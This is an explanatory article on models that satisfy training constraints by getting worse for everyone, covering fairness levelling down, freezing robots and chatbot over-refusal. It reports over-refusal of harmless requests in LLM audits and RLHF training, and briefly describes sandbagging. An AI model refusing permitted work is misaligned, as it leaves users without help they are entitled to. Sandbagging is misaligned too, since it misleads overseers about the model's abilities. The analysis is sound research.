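# When Training Meets Safety Constraints by Making a Model Worse for Everyone

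## What it means to meet a constraint by getting worse

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers in many small steps until it performs a task well, such as predicting which borrowers will repay, finding tumours in scans or answering questions. Often the model must also satisfy a *constraint*, which is a condition other than performing the task well. A lender may have to approve men and women at equal rates. A chatbot should not help anyone build a weapon, an image classifier should correctly label pictures that an attacker has altered, and a forecasting system should not express more confidence than its record justifies.

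A model can satisfy a constraint by becoming less useful for everyone. For example, a lender's model can turn down nearly all applicants, men and women alike, or a chatbot can refuse chemistry homework along with questions about weapons. Both pass their developers' tests. Sometimes nothing better is possible, and the developer has to decide whether the constraint is worth the loss of usefulness. But sometimes a different model would have passed the same test and stayed useful. That is an engineering failure, and it is easy to miss because the number people check looks fine.

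### Loss, constraint and penalty weight

Training reduces a number called the *loss*, f, which measures how badly the model does its task. The constraint adds a second number, g, and a limit, ε. For a chatbot, g might be the share of harmful requests it answers, and ε might be 2%. The constrained problem is to make f as small as possible while keeping g ≤ ε.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, point out that developers often solve an easier problem instead. They pick a *penalty weight* c and minimise f + c·g. The weight sets how much g counts relative to f, but the limit ε is no longer in the formula, so training doesn't directly control where g ends up. If the weight is too small, the model breaks the constraint, and if it is too large, the model goes further than the constraint requires and performs worse as a result. Finding a value in between takes trial and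 error. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, it took seven full training runs to find a weight for a network that had to have at least half its parameters at zero.

For some problems, no penalty weight works. One example is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. If ε = 0.8, the best permitted answer has a loss of 0.6. Any weight below 1 puts the minimum at x = π/2, where the loss is 0 but sin x is 1, which is over the limit. Any weight above 1 puts it at x = 0, where sin x is 0, far under the limit, and the loss is 1. A developer who insists on the constraint therefore ends up with a loss of 1 when 0.6 was possible. In convex problems, where the trade-off curve has no dents, a suitable weight exists, but the developer still has to find it. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. One remedy is to adjust the weight during training, raising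 it while the model breaks the constraint and lowering it when there is slack.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined how an excessive penalty weight affects language model responses. Their method leaves the model unchanged and has it write several responses, then selects the one with the highest helpfulness minus λ times harmfulness, where λ is the penalty weight. For two models of about 3 billion parameters, they found a value λ* below which the selected responses broke the harm limit. Above λ*, the responses stayed within the limit, but helpfulness fell further than the limit required. For the Llama model, λ* was 0.6, and a weight of 2.0 lowered helpfulness for only a marginal reduction in harm.

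The result depends on the scorer, though. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, helpfulness and harmlessness scores hardly changed with the weight. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge conflating the two qualities. Its ratings of them correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated scoring models, so a loss of helpfulness is hard to detect with this judge.

### Solutions nobody wants

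Most constraints have at least one solution that meets them fully but is useless. For example, a classifier may be required to give two groups favourable decisions at the same rate. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, observe that it can do this by approving any share of people, from 0% to 100%, as long as the share is the same in each group. A lender that rejects everyone therefore meets the requirement. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses everything never answers a harmful request. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the event happens, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

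Nobody would knowingly release any of these models, but they matter because training can move a model partway toward them. A model that refuses somewhat more, or moves somewhat closer to the average, does better on the constraint. Only the loss f discourages this, and only to the extent that it measures what the model is losing.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, 900 harmless and 100 harmful, and its developer will let it answer at most 2 of the harmful ones.

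| Model | Harmless requests answered (of 900) | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 900 | 30 | No |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Model X | 600 | 2 | Yes |
| Model Y | 880 | 2 | Yes |

Losses are measured against the *baseline model*, the comparable model trained without the constraint. Models X and Y both meet the constraint, but Y *dominates* X because it answers 280 more harmless requests and no more harmful ones. A model is dominated when another attainable model is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. A model is attainable if somebody could build it with the available data, computing power and methods. The *frontier* is the set of attainable models that no other attainable model dominates.

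X loses 300 harmless answers relative to the baseline. If Y is the best model anyone can build within the limit, 20 of those are a *necessary loss*, meaning that every attainable model that meets the constraint loses at least that many. The other 280 are an *avoidable loss*, because another attainable model meets the same constraint without losing them. If instead nobody can build Y or anything else better than X within the limit, all 300 are necessary. X behaves identically in both cases, so testing X alone can't show which one holds.

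Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, gives a real pair that comes close to X and Y. The model was small and read both images and text. Without safety-budget training, it gave harmful help on 17.1% of 1,037 adversarial prompts and refused 3% of 100 harmless queries that merely look risky. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests cut harmful help to 5.0% but raised refusals of the harmless queries to 25%. Training under limits on both harmful help and refusals resulted in rates of 4.8% and 4%, respectively. Han describes the instruction as moving the model along the curve that trades safety against helpfulness, but the trained model did better on both measures, so the instructed model was inside the curve.

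The difference was smaller on a wider pool of 400 harmless queries, 7.3% refused against at most 2%, so the size of the loss depends on how many awkward cases the test contains. On a separate benchmark of attacks hidden in images, the instructed model gave harmful help slightly less often than the trained one, 12.4% against 12.8%. If that benchmark counts as a further measure, neither model strictly dominates the other, and domination becomes rarer as more measures are added.

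### A three-part test

The example yields a test for the failure. A model has met a constraint by getting needlessly worse when all three of these hold:

1. The model meets the constraint.
2. Compared with the baseline, it performs worse on cases that the constraint was not about.
3. An attainable model meets the same constraint and avoids that fall, or most of it.

Even the first takes some care, because a constraint is only as reliable as the tool used to measure it. Han used an automatic scorer that reported an 18% refusal rate on harmless training queries when the labelled rate was 2%, so the training procedure kept correcting for refusals that weren't happening. The second requires a baseline and a decision about which cases the constraint covers. In the chatbot example, the constraint excludes the 900 harmless requests by design, but real requests are seldom sorted so clearly.

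Attainability is by far the hardest to establish. The same problem arises in US discrimination law. A person can challenge a lender's model for its unequal effects even if nobody intended them. The lender can reply that the model serves a legitimate business need, but the challenger can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) asked how to define such an alternative mathematically.

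Laufer and colleagues first show that, provided no two applicants are identical, someone can always write a rule that has perfect accuracy on one set of past data and zero disparity on another. The rule stores the right answers for the first set and approves everyone in the second, so it is useless for new applicants. Better results on existing records therefore prove little about a rival model. Laufer and colleagues require that one can *reasonably project* that the rival will be equally accurate and have a significantly smaller disparity on new applicants.

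Their second finding is that certifying whether a better alternative exists is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a close approximation to the least discriminatory model can be found efficiently if the population's statistics are known, so this difficulty protects only lenders whose models are already close to the least discriminatory one.

 

Mathematical limits do make some losses necessary. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that 1,000 loan applicants are split evenly between two groups, and that 300 in the first group and 200 in the second would repay. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 500 people, which is 60% of one group and 40% of the other. Equalising the approval rates requires at least 100 wrong decisions, such as rejecting 100 good applicants from the first group. With equal rates, accuracy can therefore reach 90% but no higher. Laufer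 and colleagues prove more generally that the trade-off begins only above a threshold of performance, which they judge few real models reach. Their proof assumes that every outcome is known in advance, so it shows that an alternative exists in theory, but a developer may still be unable to train it.

In practice, many different models reach the same accuracy while deciding differently about individuals, which is called model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes that, because of this, developers who make some effort can almost certainly find a model less discriminatory than their baseline. Laufer and colleagues tried a crude search, retraining a standard classifier up to 100 times on reshuffled samples of a common benchmark dataset and keeping the version with the smallest disparity on separate data. Trying more versions reduced the average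 disparity on fresh test data without making the model less useful to the firm.

A single working counterexample is enough to show that a loss was avoidable. Showing that a loss was necessary is harder, because a counterexample may exist even if a hundred attempts to find one have failed. It requires stronger evidence, such as a proof of the kind above.

### Three general causes

The most common cause is an objective that does not measure what the model loses. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the textbook example of a cancer that affects fewer than 1% of people. A classifier that always answers "no cancer" misses every patient who has it, yet is over 99% accurate. Similarly, if training scores a chatbot only on harmful answers, refusing a homework question does not lower its score. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) describes safety training that penalizes such refusals. It keeps the model close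 to a helpful but unsafe reference model on ordinary instructions and uses constraints to handle harmful requests.

Another cause is an objective that measures the gap between groups but not how well each group does. Suppose a screening system finds 90% of cancers in one group of patients and 70% in another. Finding 90% in both groups would close the gap, but so would finding 50% in both. Both outcomes get a perfect score on a measure of the gap, which is why Mittelstadt and colleagues call most such measures underspecified. Closing a gap by making results worse for the better-off group, or for every group, is called levelling down.

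Gaps between groups also complicate the idea of domination. A model with error rates of 10% and 15% in two groups dominates one that errs 20% of the time in both, if only the error rates count. If the gap also counts, neither dominates, because the second model has the smaller gap. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) uses a frontier that includes the gap, which matches the ordinary frontier only when the inputs are balanced between the groups. The three-part test avoids this problem by comparing models that meet the same constraint, so a model that exceeds the allowed gap cannot count as better.

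The remaining cause is that the model cannot tell the cases apart. In the chatbot example, the baseline answers 900 harmless and 30 harmful requests. If it cannot distinguish the two, it can cut its harmful answers from 30 to 2 only by refusing 14 out of every 15 requests it now answers, which leaves 60 harmless answers out of 900. X still gives 600, so it can evidently tell them apart to some degree. It loses about eleven harmless answers for each harmful one it stops, while Y loses fewer than one. Whether X's loss is necessary depends on whether better data or a better method would help it distinguish the requests more accurately. Mittelstadt and colleagues note the same problem in fairness work, where a model that cannot infer people's group membership has no informed way to treat the groups differently and may end up raising or lowering performance for all of them.

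### The robot that stands still

A robot can satisfy a safety constraint by becoming useless. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes how, in a dense crowd past a certain level of complexity, a mobile robot's planning software classes every forward path as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes pointless detours. A stopped robot avoids running into anyone but makes no deliveries.

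Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot will still freeze in a dense enough crowd even if it predicts every pedestrian's path perfectly. Uncertainty had seemed the likely cause, because predictions of where each pedestrian will be spread out with time until they cover the floor. But suppose the planner knows every path exactly and scores each route by its length plus penalties for collisions, with lower scores being better. The floor area is fixed, and each extra pedestrian takes up some of it. As the crowd grows, even the lowest score rises without bound, and the robot freezes.

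Yet people cross crowded rooms all the time because they make way for one another, so a usable path typically exists. Trautman calls the freezing suboptimal for this reason. The planner assumed that the robot's actions would not affect pedestrians' paths, so it could not distinguish a crowd that would part from one that would not. This assumption made freezing unavoidable until the planner modelled the robot and the pedestrians as adjusting to each other.

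Trautman tested this over 488 runs in a university dining hall. At close to one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner performed about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Its caution did not make it safer, because swerving to avoid everybody can also be dangerous, and one robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

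Some of the loss may still be necessary. *Frozone* (2020) notes that beyond a certain crowd density, freezing is hard to avoid completely without human cooperation, and aims only to reduce it in moderately dense crowds. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of guide robots for blind people, calls freezing an ongoing challenge and attributes it to planners that put safety first by drawing oversized no-go zones around pedestrians.

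### Three things that look similar

A high refusal rate may simply reflect a choice along the frontier. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 language models for how often they refused harmless requests and how often they gave unsafe answers to harmful ones. On one benchmark, Falcon-3-7B refused 9.47% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.00% of harmful ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and gave unsafe answers to 29.71%. Neither model was better on both measures, so a children's tutoring service and a research laboratory could reasonably choose differently between them.

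Llama-3-8B is harder to defend as a choice, because Qwen-2.5-7B did better on both measures. Llama refused 11.12% of harmless requests and answered 0.30% of harmful ones unsafely, compared with 0.80% and 0.16% for Qwen. Across all 21 models, the two faults were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). If every model had been on a single frontier, those that refused more harmless requests would have answered fewer harmful ones unsafely. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that much of the refusing is avoidable. The models have different training histories and were compared on only two measures, and the two automatic judges in the audit often disagreed about what counted as harmful. The frontier that Al Hasan and Biswas draw also covers only the models they tested, so a model on it might still be well short of what someone could build.

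If a developer deliberately removes a dangerous ability, such as knowledge of how to enhance a virus, the model gets worse at exactly what the constraint targets. The second part of the test applies only if the model also gets worse at ordinary biology.

Finally, a model may do badly on a test while keeping the ability that the test is meant to measure, which researchers call sandbagging. If a different prompt or a little further training quickly restores the old score, the model probably had the ability throughout. An over-refusing chatbot may also know the answers it withholds, but its users still have to go without them. With sandbagging, the low score may be a poor guide to how the model performs outside the test, and comparing it with the baseline's score would wrongly suggest that the model had lost the ability.

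## Equal treatment of groups achieved by serving them worse

Three common definitions of equal treatment for models that make yes-or-no decisions each compare a rate between groups. *Demographic parity* compares selection rates, the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. *Equal opportunity* looks only at people who merit that decision, such as loan applicants who would repay, and compares the share of them who get it, known as the true positive rate or recall. *Equalised odds* compares both true positive rates and false positive rates. In lending, the false positive rate is the share of applicants who get a loan among those who would not repay it.

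Write Ŷ = 1 for a favourable decision, Y = 1 for a person who qualifies, and A for the group. For groups 0 and 1, the definitions are:

- Demographic parity: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)
- Equal opportunity: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)
- Equalised odds: the equal-opportunity equation, and the same equation with Y = 0

A lender can meet one definition of fairness and fail another. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay, compared with 30 of 100 in the other, and the lender approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't in each group. This satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds. But the lender approves 56 people in the first group and 38 in the second, so it fails demographic parity.

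All three definitions constrain the gap between the groups but not how well each group is served, so whether anyone benefits depends on how the developer chooses among the models that meet the definition.

### Why parity pulls the better-off group down

Developers usually choose the most accurate model that passes a parity test, and Mittelstadt and colleagues trace levelling down to this combination of parity and accuracy. Reversing a decision that a classifier made with 95% confidence raises the chance of an error from 5% to 95%, while reversing one made with 52% confidence raises it only from 48% to 52%, which barely reduces expected accuracy.

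Both groups contain borderline cases like this. The way to close a gap with the least loss of accuracy is therefore to approve borderline cases the classifier had refused in the worse-off group, and refuse borderline cases it had approved in the better-off group, until the two rates meet. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level would mean reversing decisions the classifier was more sure of. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Corbett-Davies and colleagues that adjusting both groups is optimal if the classifier's confidence is well calibrated.

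The main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. It has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, meaning it more often rates Black patients who will develop the disease as low risk. The developers change Black patients' low-risk ratings to high risk, starting with the least certain ones. This causes more false alarms and lowers accuracy, but the change is reasonable because a missed cancer does far more harm than an unnecessary scan. Eventually, any further change would lower accuracy more than the developers will accept.

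If a gap remains at that point, they can close it by changing some white patients from high risk to low risk. Suppose recall was 90% for white patients and 70% for Black patients, and the first step raised recall for Black patients to 80%. Lowering recall for white patients to 80% then gives perfect equal opportunity. This second step makes the system miss 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop lung cancer, and it changes no Black patient's rating.

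Whether that loss is avoidable depends on the constraint the developers had to satisfy. If they need exact equality and cannot accept more false alarms or get better data, no other model meets the constraint, and the constraint is the problem. If the constraint were instead a minimum recall for each group, the last step would have achieved nothing.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also checked whether standard software behaves this way. They took the introductory example from Fairlearn, a widely used fairness toolkit, which trains decision trees on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They ran it three times, equalising selection rates, then true positive rates, then true negative rates. They let the trees grow to a depth of 10 instead of 4 so that the trees could distinguish men from women. Each time, the disadvantaged group's rate rose and the advantaged group's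 rate fell. The advantaged group was men under the first two constraints and women under the third.

Some of the code samples in IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360, failed to improve fairness even on their own training data. One that succeeded reweights the examples before training. On the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, it too reached parity by raising women's rate and lowering men's. A developer following normal practice would not notice the drop in men's rate, because fairness reports usually give only the difference between the groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that it's impossible to tell from these runs alone whether the losses were necessary or just the easiest way to reach parity.

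In all of these runs, the worse-off group gained. Levelling down is much harder to defend when it lowers every group's rate, because it leaves the people the constraint was meant to help worse off than before.

### When both groups can fall

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, worked out when each outcome occurs under ideal conditions. They assume complete knowledge of the population and study the rule that minimises errors while keeping the gap between groups within a limit. Their results therefore do not depend on small datasets or poor training. Their theorems cover demographic parity, equal opportunity and equality of false positive rates, each of which equalises a single rate, here called the targeted rate. The theorems do not cover equalised odds, which equalises two rates.

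The answer depends on whether the rule may use group membership. If it may, the optimal rule effectively raises the cutoff for the advantaged group and lowers it for the disadvantaged group, which can only reduce selections in the first group and increase them in the second. For any population, limiting the gap therefore never lowers the disadvantaged group's targeted rate, and neither does tightening that limit.

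The law often forbids decision rules that use group membership. Yang and colleagues give the example of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, under which a lender may not explicitly base a decision on race or gender. Two applicants who differ only in race or gender must then get the same decision. To treat the groups more equally, the lender can only make its rule stricter toward features typical of the advantaged group and more lenient toward features typical of the disadvantaged group. But some members of the disadvantaged group have features typical of the advantaged group, so the stricter treatment hurts them too. Yang and colleagues call people who resemble the other group *masked candidates*.

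In an invented example, each group has 100 people, applicants fall into three types, and the lender sees only each applicant's type.

| Type | Chance of being qualified | Members in group 1 | Members in group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 55% | 60 | 20 |
| b | 90% | 20 | 20 |
| c | 10% | 20 | 60 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the lender selects types a and b, which make up 80% of group 1 and 40% of group 0. It must then equalise the selection rates. Rejecting a person of type a raises the chance of an error from 45% to 55%, while accepting a person of type c raises it from 10% to 90%.

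| Rule | Group 1 selected | Group 0 selected | Extra expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No parity requirement | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| Without group labels: drop type a | 20% | 20% | 8 |
| Without group labels: add type c | 100% | 100% | 64 |
| Without group labels: accept a random quarter of types a and c | 40% | 40% | 22 |
| With group labels: drop 40 group-1 members of type a | 40% | 40% | 4 |

Without labels, the most accurate way to reach parity is to drop type a. A rule meant to put group 0 on equal terms with group 1 therefore halves group 0's selection rate. Group 0 loses 20 places, 11 of which would have gone to qualified people. The lender could keep group 0 at 40% by accepting a random quarter of types a and c, but that adds 22 errors instead of 8, so a developer who goes by accuracy won't choose it.

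A lender that may use group labels can keep group 0's selection rate at 40% with only 4 extra errors. If a higher selection rate counts as better, this rule dominates dropping type a, so such a lender can avoid the additional loss. Group 0 still gains nothing, because its rate was already 40% and the theorem guarantees only that the rate won't fall.

Yang and colleagues give a condition under which both groups' rates fall, or at least do not rise. For each set of features x, they compute

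ζ(x) = (η(x) − c) / ν(x),

where η is the chance that a person with those features is qualified, c is the cutoff, and ν measures how much more typical the features are of group 1 than of group 0. For the people whose decisions might change, ζ works like a price for closing the gap. The optimal rule changes the cheapest decisions first. If group 1 is the advantaged group and no feature typical of it has a higher price than any feature typical of group 0, the rule only removes people, and neither group's rate can rise. In the example, ζ is 0.05 for type a and 0.4 for type c. If the order is reversed, the rule only adds people, and neither rate can fall. Levelling up without labels is therefore possible too, but it depends on the population.

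Yang and colleagues also track precision, the share of selected people who are qualified, which a selection rate does not measure. When the rule uses group labels, the disadvantaged group's precision falls or stays the same, because its newly selected members were below the old cutoff, and the advantaged group's precision rises or stays the same. This can hurt the people who gain access. A borrower who cannot repay defaults and has a damaged credit score, and the group's record looks riskier to the next lender.

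Without labels, precision can rise or fall in each group. In the example, dropping type a raises precision from about 64% to 90% in group 1 and from 72.5% to 90% in group 0. If a report gave only precision, this would look like an improvement for both groups, even though group 0 has lost half of its places.

### Evidence up to 2022

The theorems describe the best possible rule, which trained models do not match. Experiments had already found losses for every group in models well short of that rule.

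An early method, from Pleiss and colleagues' *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), deliberately makes predictions worse for the better-served group. It does this to equalise one kind of error between groups while keeping each group's scores calibrated. For a random share of the better-served group, the method replaces each person's prediction with the group's average. Suppose a model gives borrowers who will repay an average score of 80% in one group and 65% in the other, and half of the first group will repay. Replacing the score with 50% for a random half of the first group lowers its average for good borrowers to 65%. The scores remain calibrated, because 50% is right on average for a random half of the group. But those people's scores no longer reflect anything about them except their group, and the other group's scores have not improved.

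Pleiss and colleagues proved that no method can do better than this kind of randomising while keeping the scores calibrated. A developer may therefore be able to avoid the loss, but only by relaxing one of the two conditions.

In image recognition, the losses were unintended. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared seven existing fairness methods on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs. The models had to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses or a smile, and the two groups were people the dataset labels male and not male. The table gives averages over 13 attributes for three of the methods, each listed under the ordinary model that serves as its baseline. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

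| Model | True positive rate, better-served group | True positive rate, worse-served group | Gap | Accuracy, less accurate group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task baseline | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 | 90.1 |
| With a penalty on the gap | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 | 87.9 |
| FairMixup baseline | 80.9 | 72.9 | 8.0 | 91.4 |
| With FairMixup | 47.9 | 44.3 | 3.6 | 86.4 |
| Multi-task baseline | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 | 89.5 |
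| With domain-independent training | 75.6 | 66.1 | 9.6 | 88.9 |

FairMixup, which trains on blends of the two groups, more than halved the gap between them. But its model missed more than half of the true cases in both groups, while the baseline had missed about a fifth in one and a quarter in the other. The gap penalty narrowed the difference in true positive rates but widened the difference in accuracy. The more accurate group's accuracy barely moved, from 94.5% to 94.4%, while the less accurate group's fell by more than two points.

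Domain-independent training raised true positive rates in both groups and narrowed the gap between them, though it lowered accuracy by about half a point in each. But all seven methods lowered accuracy for the less accurate group, and a developer who looked only at the gap and overall accuracy could have mistaken this for an ordinary trade-off.

Zietlow and colleagues attribute the problem to enforcing equality on the training data. A large neural network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which leaves both groups with close to zero error and a penalty on the gap between them with nothing to correct. The errors that matter occur on new images. Statisticians split such errors into noise in the labels, bias (the model's systematic misfit) and variance (how much its predictions depend on the particular training sample). For a large network and a dataset with a single label per image,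 the first two nearly vanish, and the gap between groups A and B is roughly |V_A − V_B|, the difference in variance. Measuring that difference requires images kept out of training (held-out data), and none of the methods used any to enforce equality.

Yet the gaps on new images shrank. Zietlow and colleagues point out that a constant or random classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equalised odds perfectly, so anything that makes a model generally worse can narrow the gap. They suggest that the penalties may just have added noise to training. This is plausible, but they did not isolate noise as the cause.

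Their own remedy, generating additional synthetic training images, raised accuracy from 94.5% to 94.6% in one group and from 90.1% to 90.4% in the other. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 12.5 to 15.1 points, so this model is not proof that the other methods' losses were avoidable under equal opportunity.

In a further experiment, Zietlow and colleagues split people into four groups, by gender and by whether the attribute was present, and generated more images for whichever group was doing worst on held-out data. Accuracy in the worst-off group rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, and the gap between the genders fell from 22.0 to 12.3 points. Overall accuracy fell by 1.6 points, so the model became less accurate for some people.

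Medical images gave a similar result. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, used two large public collections of X-rays, defined groups by ethnicity, sex and age, and reported mainly on models that predict whether an X-ray is free of disease. Three of their methods penalise violations of equalised odds. As the researchers gradually raised the penalty's weight, no group improved on any measure, except where a rise in recall came with a matching fall in specificity, the share of negative cases that the model gets right. The gaps between groups closed at high weights, but the models also became much worse at ranking positive cases above negative ones, and their calibration deteriorated.

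Zhang and colleagues chose their final settings by performance in the worst-served group. The chosen model always had a low penalty weight, which did not close the gaps between groups. No method beat balancing the training data so that each group appeared equally often.

The labels in this study, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports, were unreliable. A radiologist checked 1,200 reports that the software had labeled as showing no disease and agreed with the label in only 64.1% of cases. Agreement was lowest for the oldest patients, for whom the models also appeared to perform worst. Part of the gap may therefore come from bad labels, and forcing a model to close it would make the model worse to compensate for errors in the data.

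A study of hospital records found a similar effect. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning for Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, long stays and readmission within 30 days. They used three databases, the largest with about 8 million admissions and the smallest with about 26,000 intensive-care patients. They penalised violations of all three parity definitions, with weights from 0.001 to 10. The penalties degraded performance and introduced differences in calibration between groups. Zhang and colleagues describe this earlier work as showing reduced performance for all protected groups, but Pfohl and colleagues stress how much the trade-offs varied.

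### Newer tests

One objection to the older studies is that weak baselines or poor settings may have distorted them. To rule this out, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, carefully tuned an ordinary model on each of seven image datasets and tuned 13 alternative methods just as carefully. This took more than 10,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. For every method and dataset, they recorded whether each group did better or worse than under the ordinary model.

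The benchmark contains 90 such comparisons, because one method could not run on one of the datasets. On test data, both groups did worse in 39 of them and both did better in 29. In 9, the worse-off group gained and the better-off group lost, which is the trade-off people usually expect from a fairness method. In the remaining 13, the better-off group gained and the worse-off group lost. GapReg, a method that penalises the gap directly, left both groups worse off on five of the seven datasets and never improved both.

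Some of this is noise. Many of the differences are small, and GapReg had the same outcome on test data as on validation data, which the researchers used to choose settings, for only two of the seven datasets. But harm to both groups was still the most common result after careful tuning, so poor tuning can't be the whole explanation.

RandAugment, the most reliable method in the benchmark, was not designed for fairness. It randomly distorts the training images, for instance by rotating them or changing their colours. Tan and colleagues count it as a success for both groups on all seven datasets, but their average results show that the accuracy gap grew on five. Like the synthetic images in the earlier study, RandAugment serves people better without reliably meeting a parity constraint.

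Determining whether a loss was avoidable requires comparing methods that reach similar parity. One of the datasets, HAM10000, contains about 10,000 images of malignant and benign skin lesions from younger and older patients. Tan and colleagues score each model on this dataset by how well it ranks malignant lesions above benign ones, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Overall ranking score | Worse-served group | Equalised-odds score (100 = equal) |
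|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned ordinary model | 88.4 | 84.7 | 86.8 |
| GapReg | 85.0 | 82.6 | 98.2 |
| OxonFair | 88.5 | 83.8 | 99.3 |

OxonFair adjusts a model's decisions after training. It came closer to equalised odds than GapReg did, with a far smaller drop in ranking score, which suggests that most of GapReg's loss was avoidable. However, the ranking score ignores the threshold between malignant and benign, which is what OxonFair changes. Only 14% of the lesions are malignant, and a model that flagged almost no lesions would also score close to 100 on equalised odds. A fair comparison would need the number of cancers each method finds in each group.

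Adjusting decisions after training can reduce accuracy, even for the worst-served group. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested a method that learns separate thresholds for each group to satisfy equalised odds. It used US census data and four prediction tasks, including income and employment. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both for the population as a whole and for the worst-served group, with groups defined by race and sex combined. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to qualified and unqualified people, fell by 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 points for the worst-served group.

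This result is consistent with the theorem that group labels protect the disadvantaged group, even though the method uses labels, because the theorem concerns one targeted rate and equalised odds has two. The combinations of true and false positive rates that a model can achieve for a group depend on how well it can predict that group's members. Equalised odds requires a single combination that is achievable for every group, so the group that is hardest to predict limits all the others. That combination may not suit the hardest-to-predict group either, if the share of qualified people differs between groups.

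Tomar also reports, however, that only 1.7% of the cases where the thresholds narrowed a gap stayed within one percentage point of the ordinary model's accuracy. An auditor who required that margin would have rejected nearly all of the damaging models. In the few cases that remained, hidden harm to subgroups was no more common than expected from rerunning the ordinary model with a different random seed.

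*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that fairness methods do not always harm everyone. It applied eight methods to 44 prediction tasks based on tables of personal data, such as income, credit and criminal records. Depending on the method, disadvantaged groups gained from a large rise in their selection rates in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, while advantaged groups' rates fell by a large amount in 31.3% to 62.5%. Methods that improved fairness more also changed both groups' selection rates more.

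These results fit the theory for rules that can use group membership, since tables like these often list sex, race or age. They are less reassuring than they look, because selection and true positive rates can rise while precision falls. A group can receive more favourable decisions and still get worse predictions, so the gains Chen and colleagues found are compatible with the accuracy losses Tomar found.

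Chen and colleagues then applied the best existing method only to the disadvantaged groups, leaving decisions about everyone else unchanged. The disadvantaged groups still gained, the advantaged groups lost nothing, and overall accuracy was about the same as when the method covered everyone. The overall selection rate rose by only 0.01 on average. They call this a preliminary exploration, and the approach works only where the developer may treat groups differently and can slightly increase the number of favourable decisions. Under those conditions, the result suggests that much of the advantaged groups' earlier loss was avoidable.

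Levelling down also happens outside the laboratory, through the advertising market. Platforms deliver job, housing and credit advertisements unevenly between groups, and Meta agreed in a legal settlement to reduce the unevenness. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced it, according to the settlement's measures. But the system also made these advertisements more expensive to deliver, so fewer people saw them. The measures did not require the total audience to stay the same size.

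*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reproduces the effect in simulation. When other advertisers compete strongly for the same users, the platform's most profitable way to equalise delivery is to show the advertisement less often to the better-off group, which benefits no group. In the simulations, requiring the platform to show the advertisement as many times in total as before prevented levelling down, and the platform bore the cost.

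## Harmlessness training that refuses harmless requests

A harmlessness score, like a measure of the gap between groups, doesn't reflect how well a model serves people, so a chatbot can score well by refusing whatever sounds dangerous. Researchers call refusing a harmless request *over-refusal*, and giving unsafe content in response to a harmful request *harmful compliance*.

### How training rewarded evasive answers

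The AI company Anthropic ran into this problem with an early assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies, and a separate *preference model* learned to predict their choices. The assistant then learned, by trial and error, to write replies that the preference model scored highly.

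The crowdworkers produced two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, they asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more harmful* reply, which taught the preference model to score such replies low.

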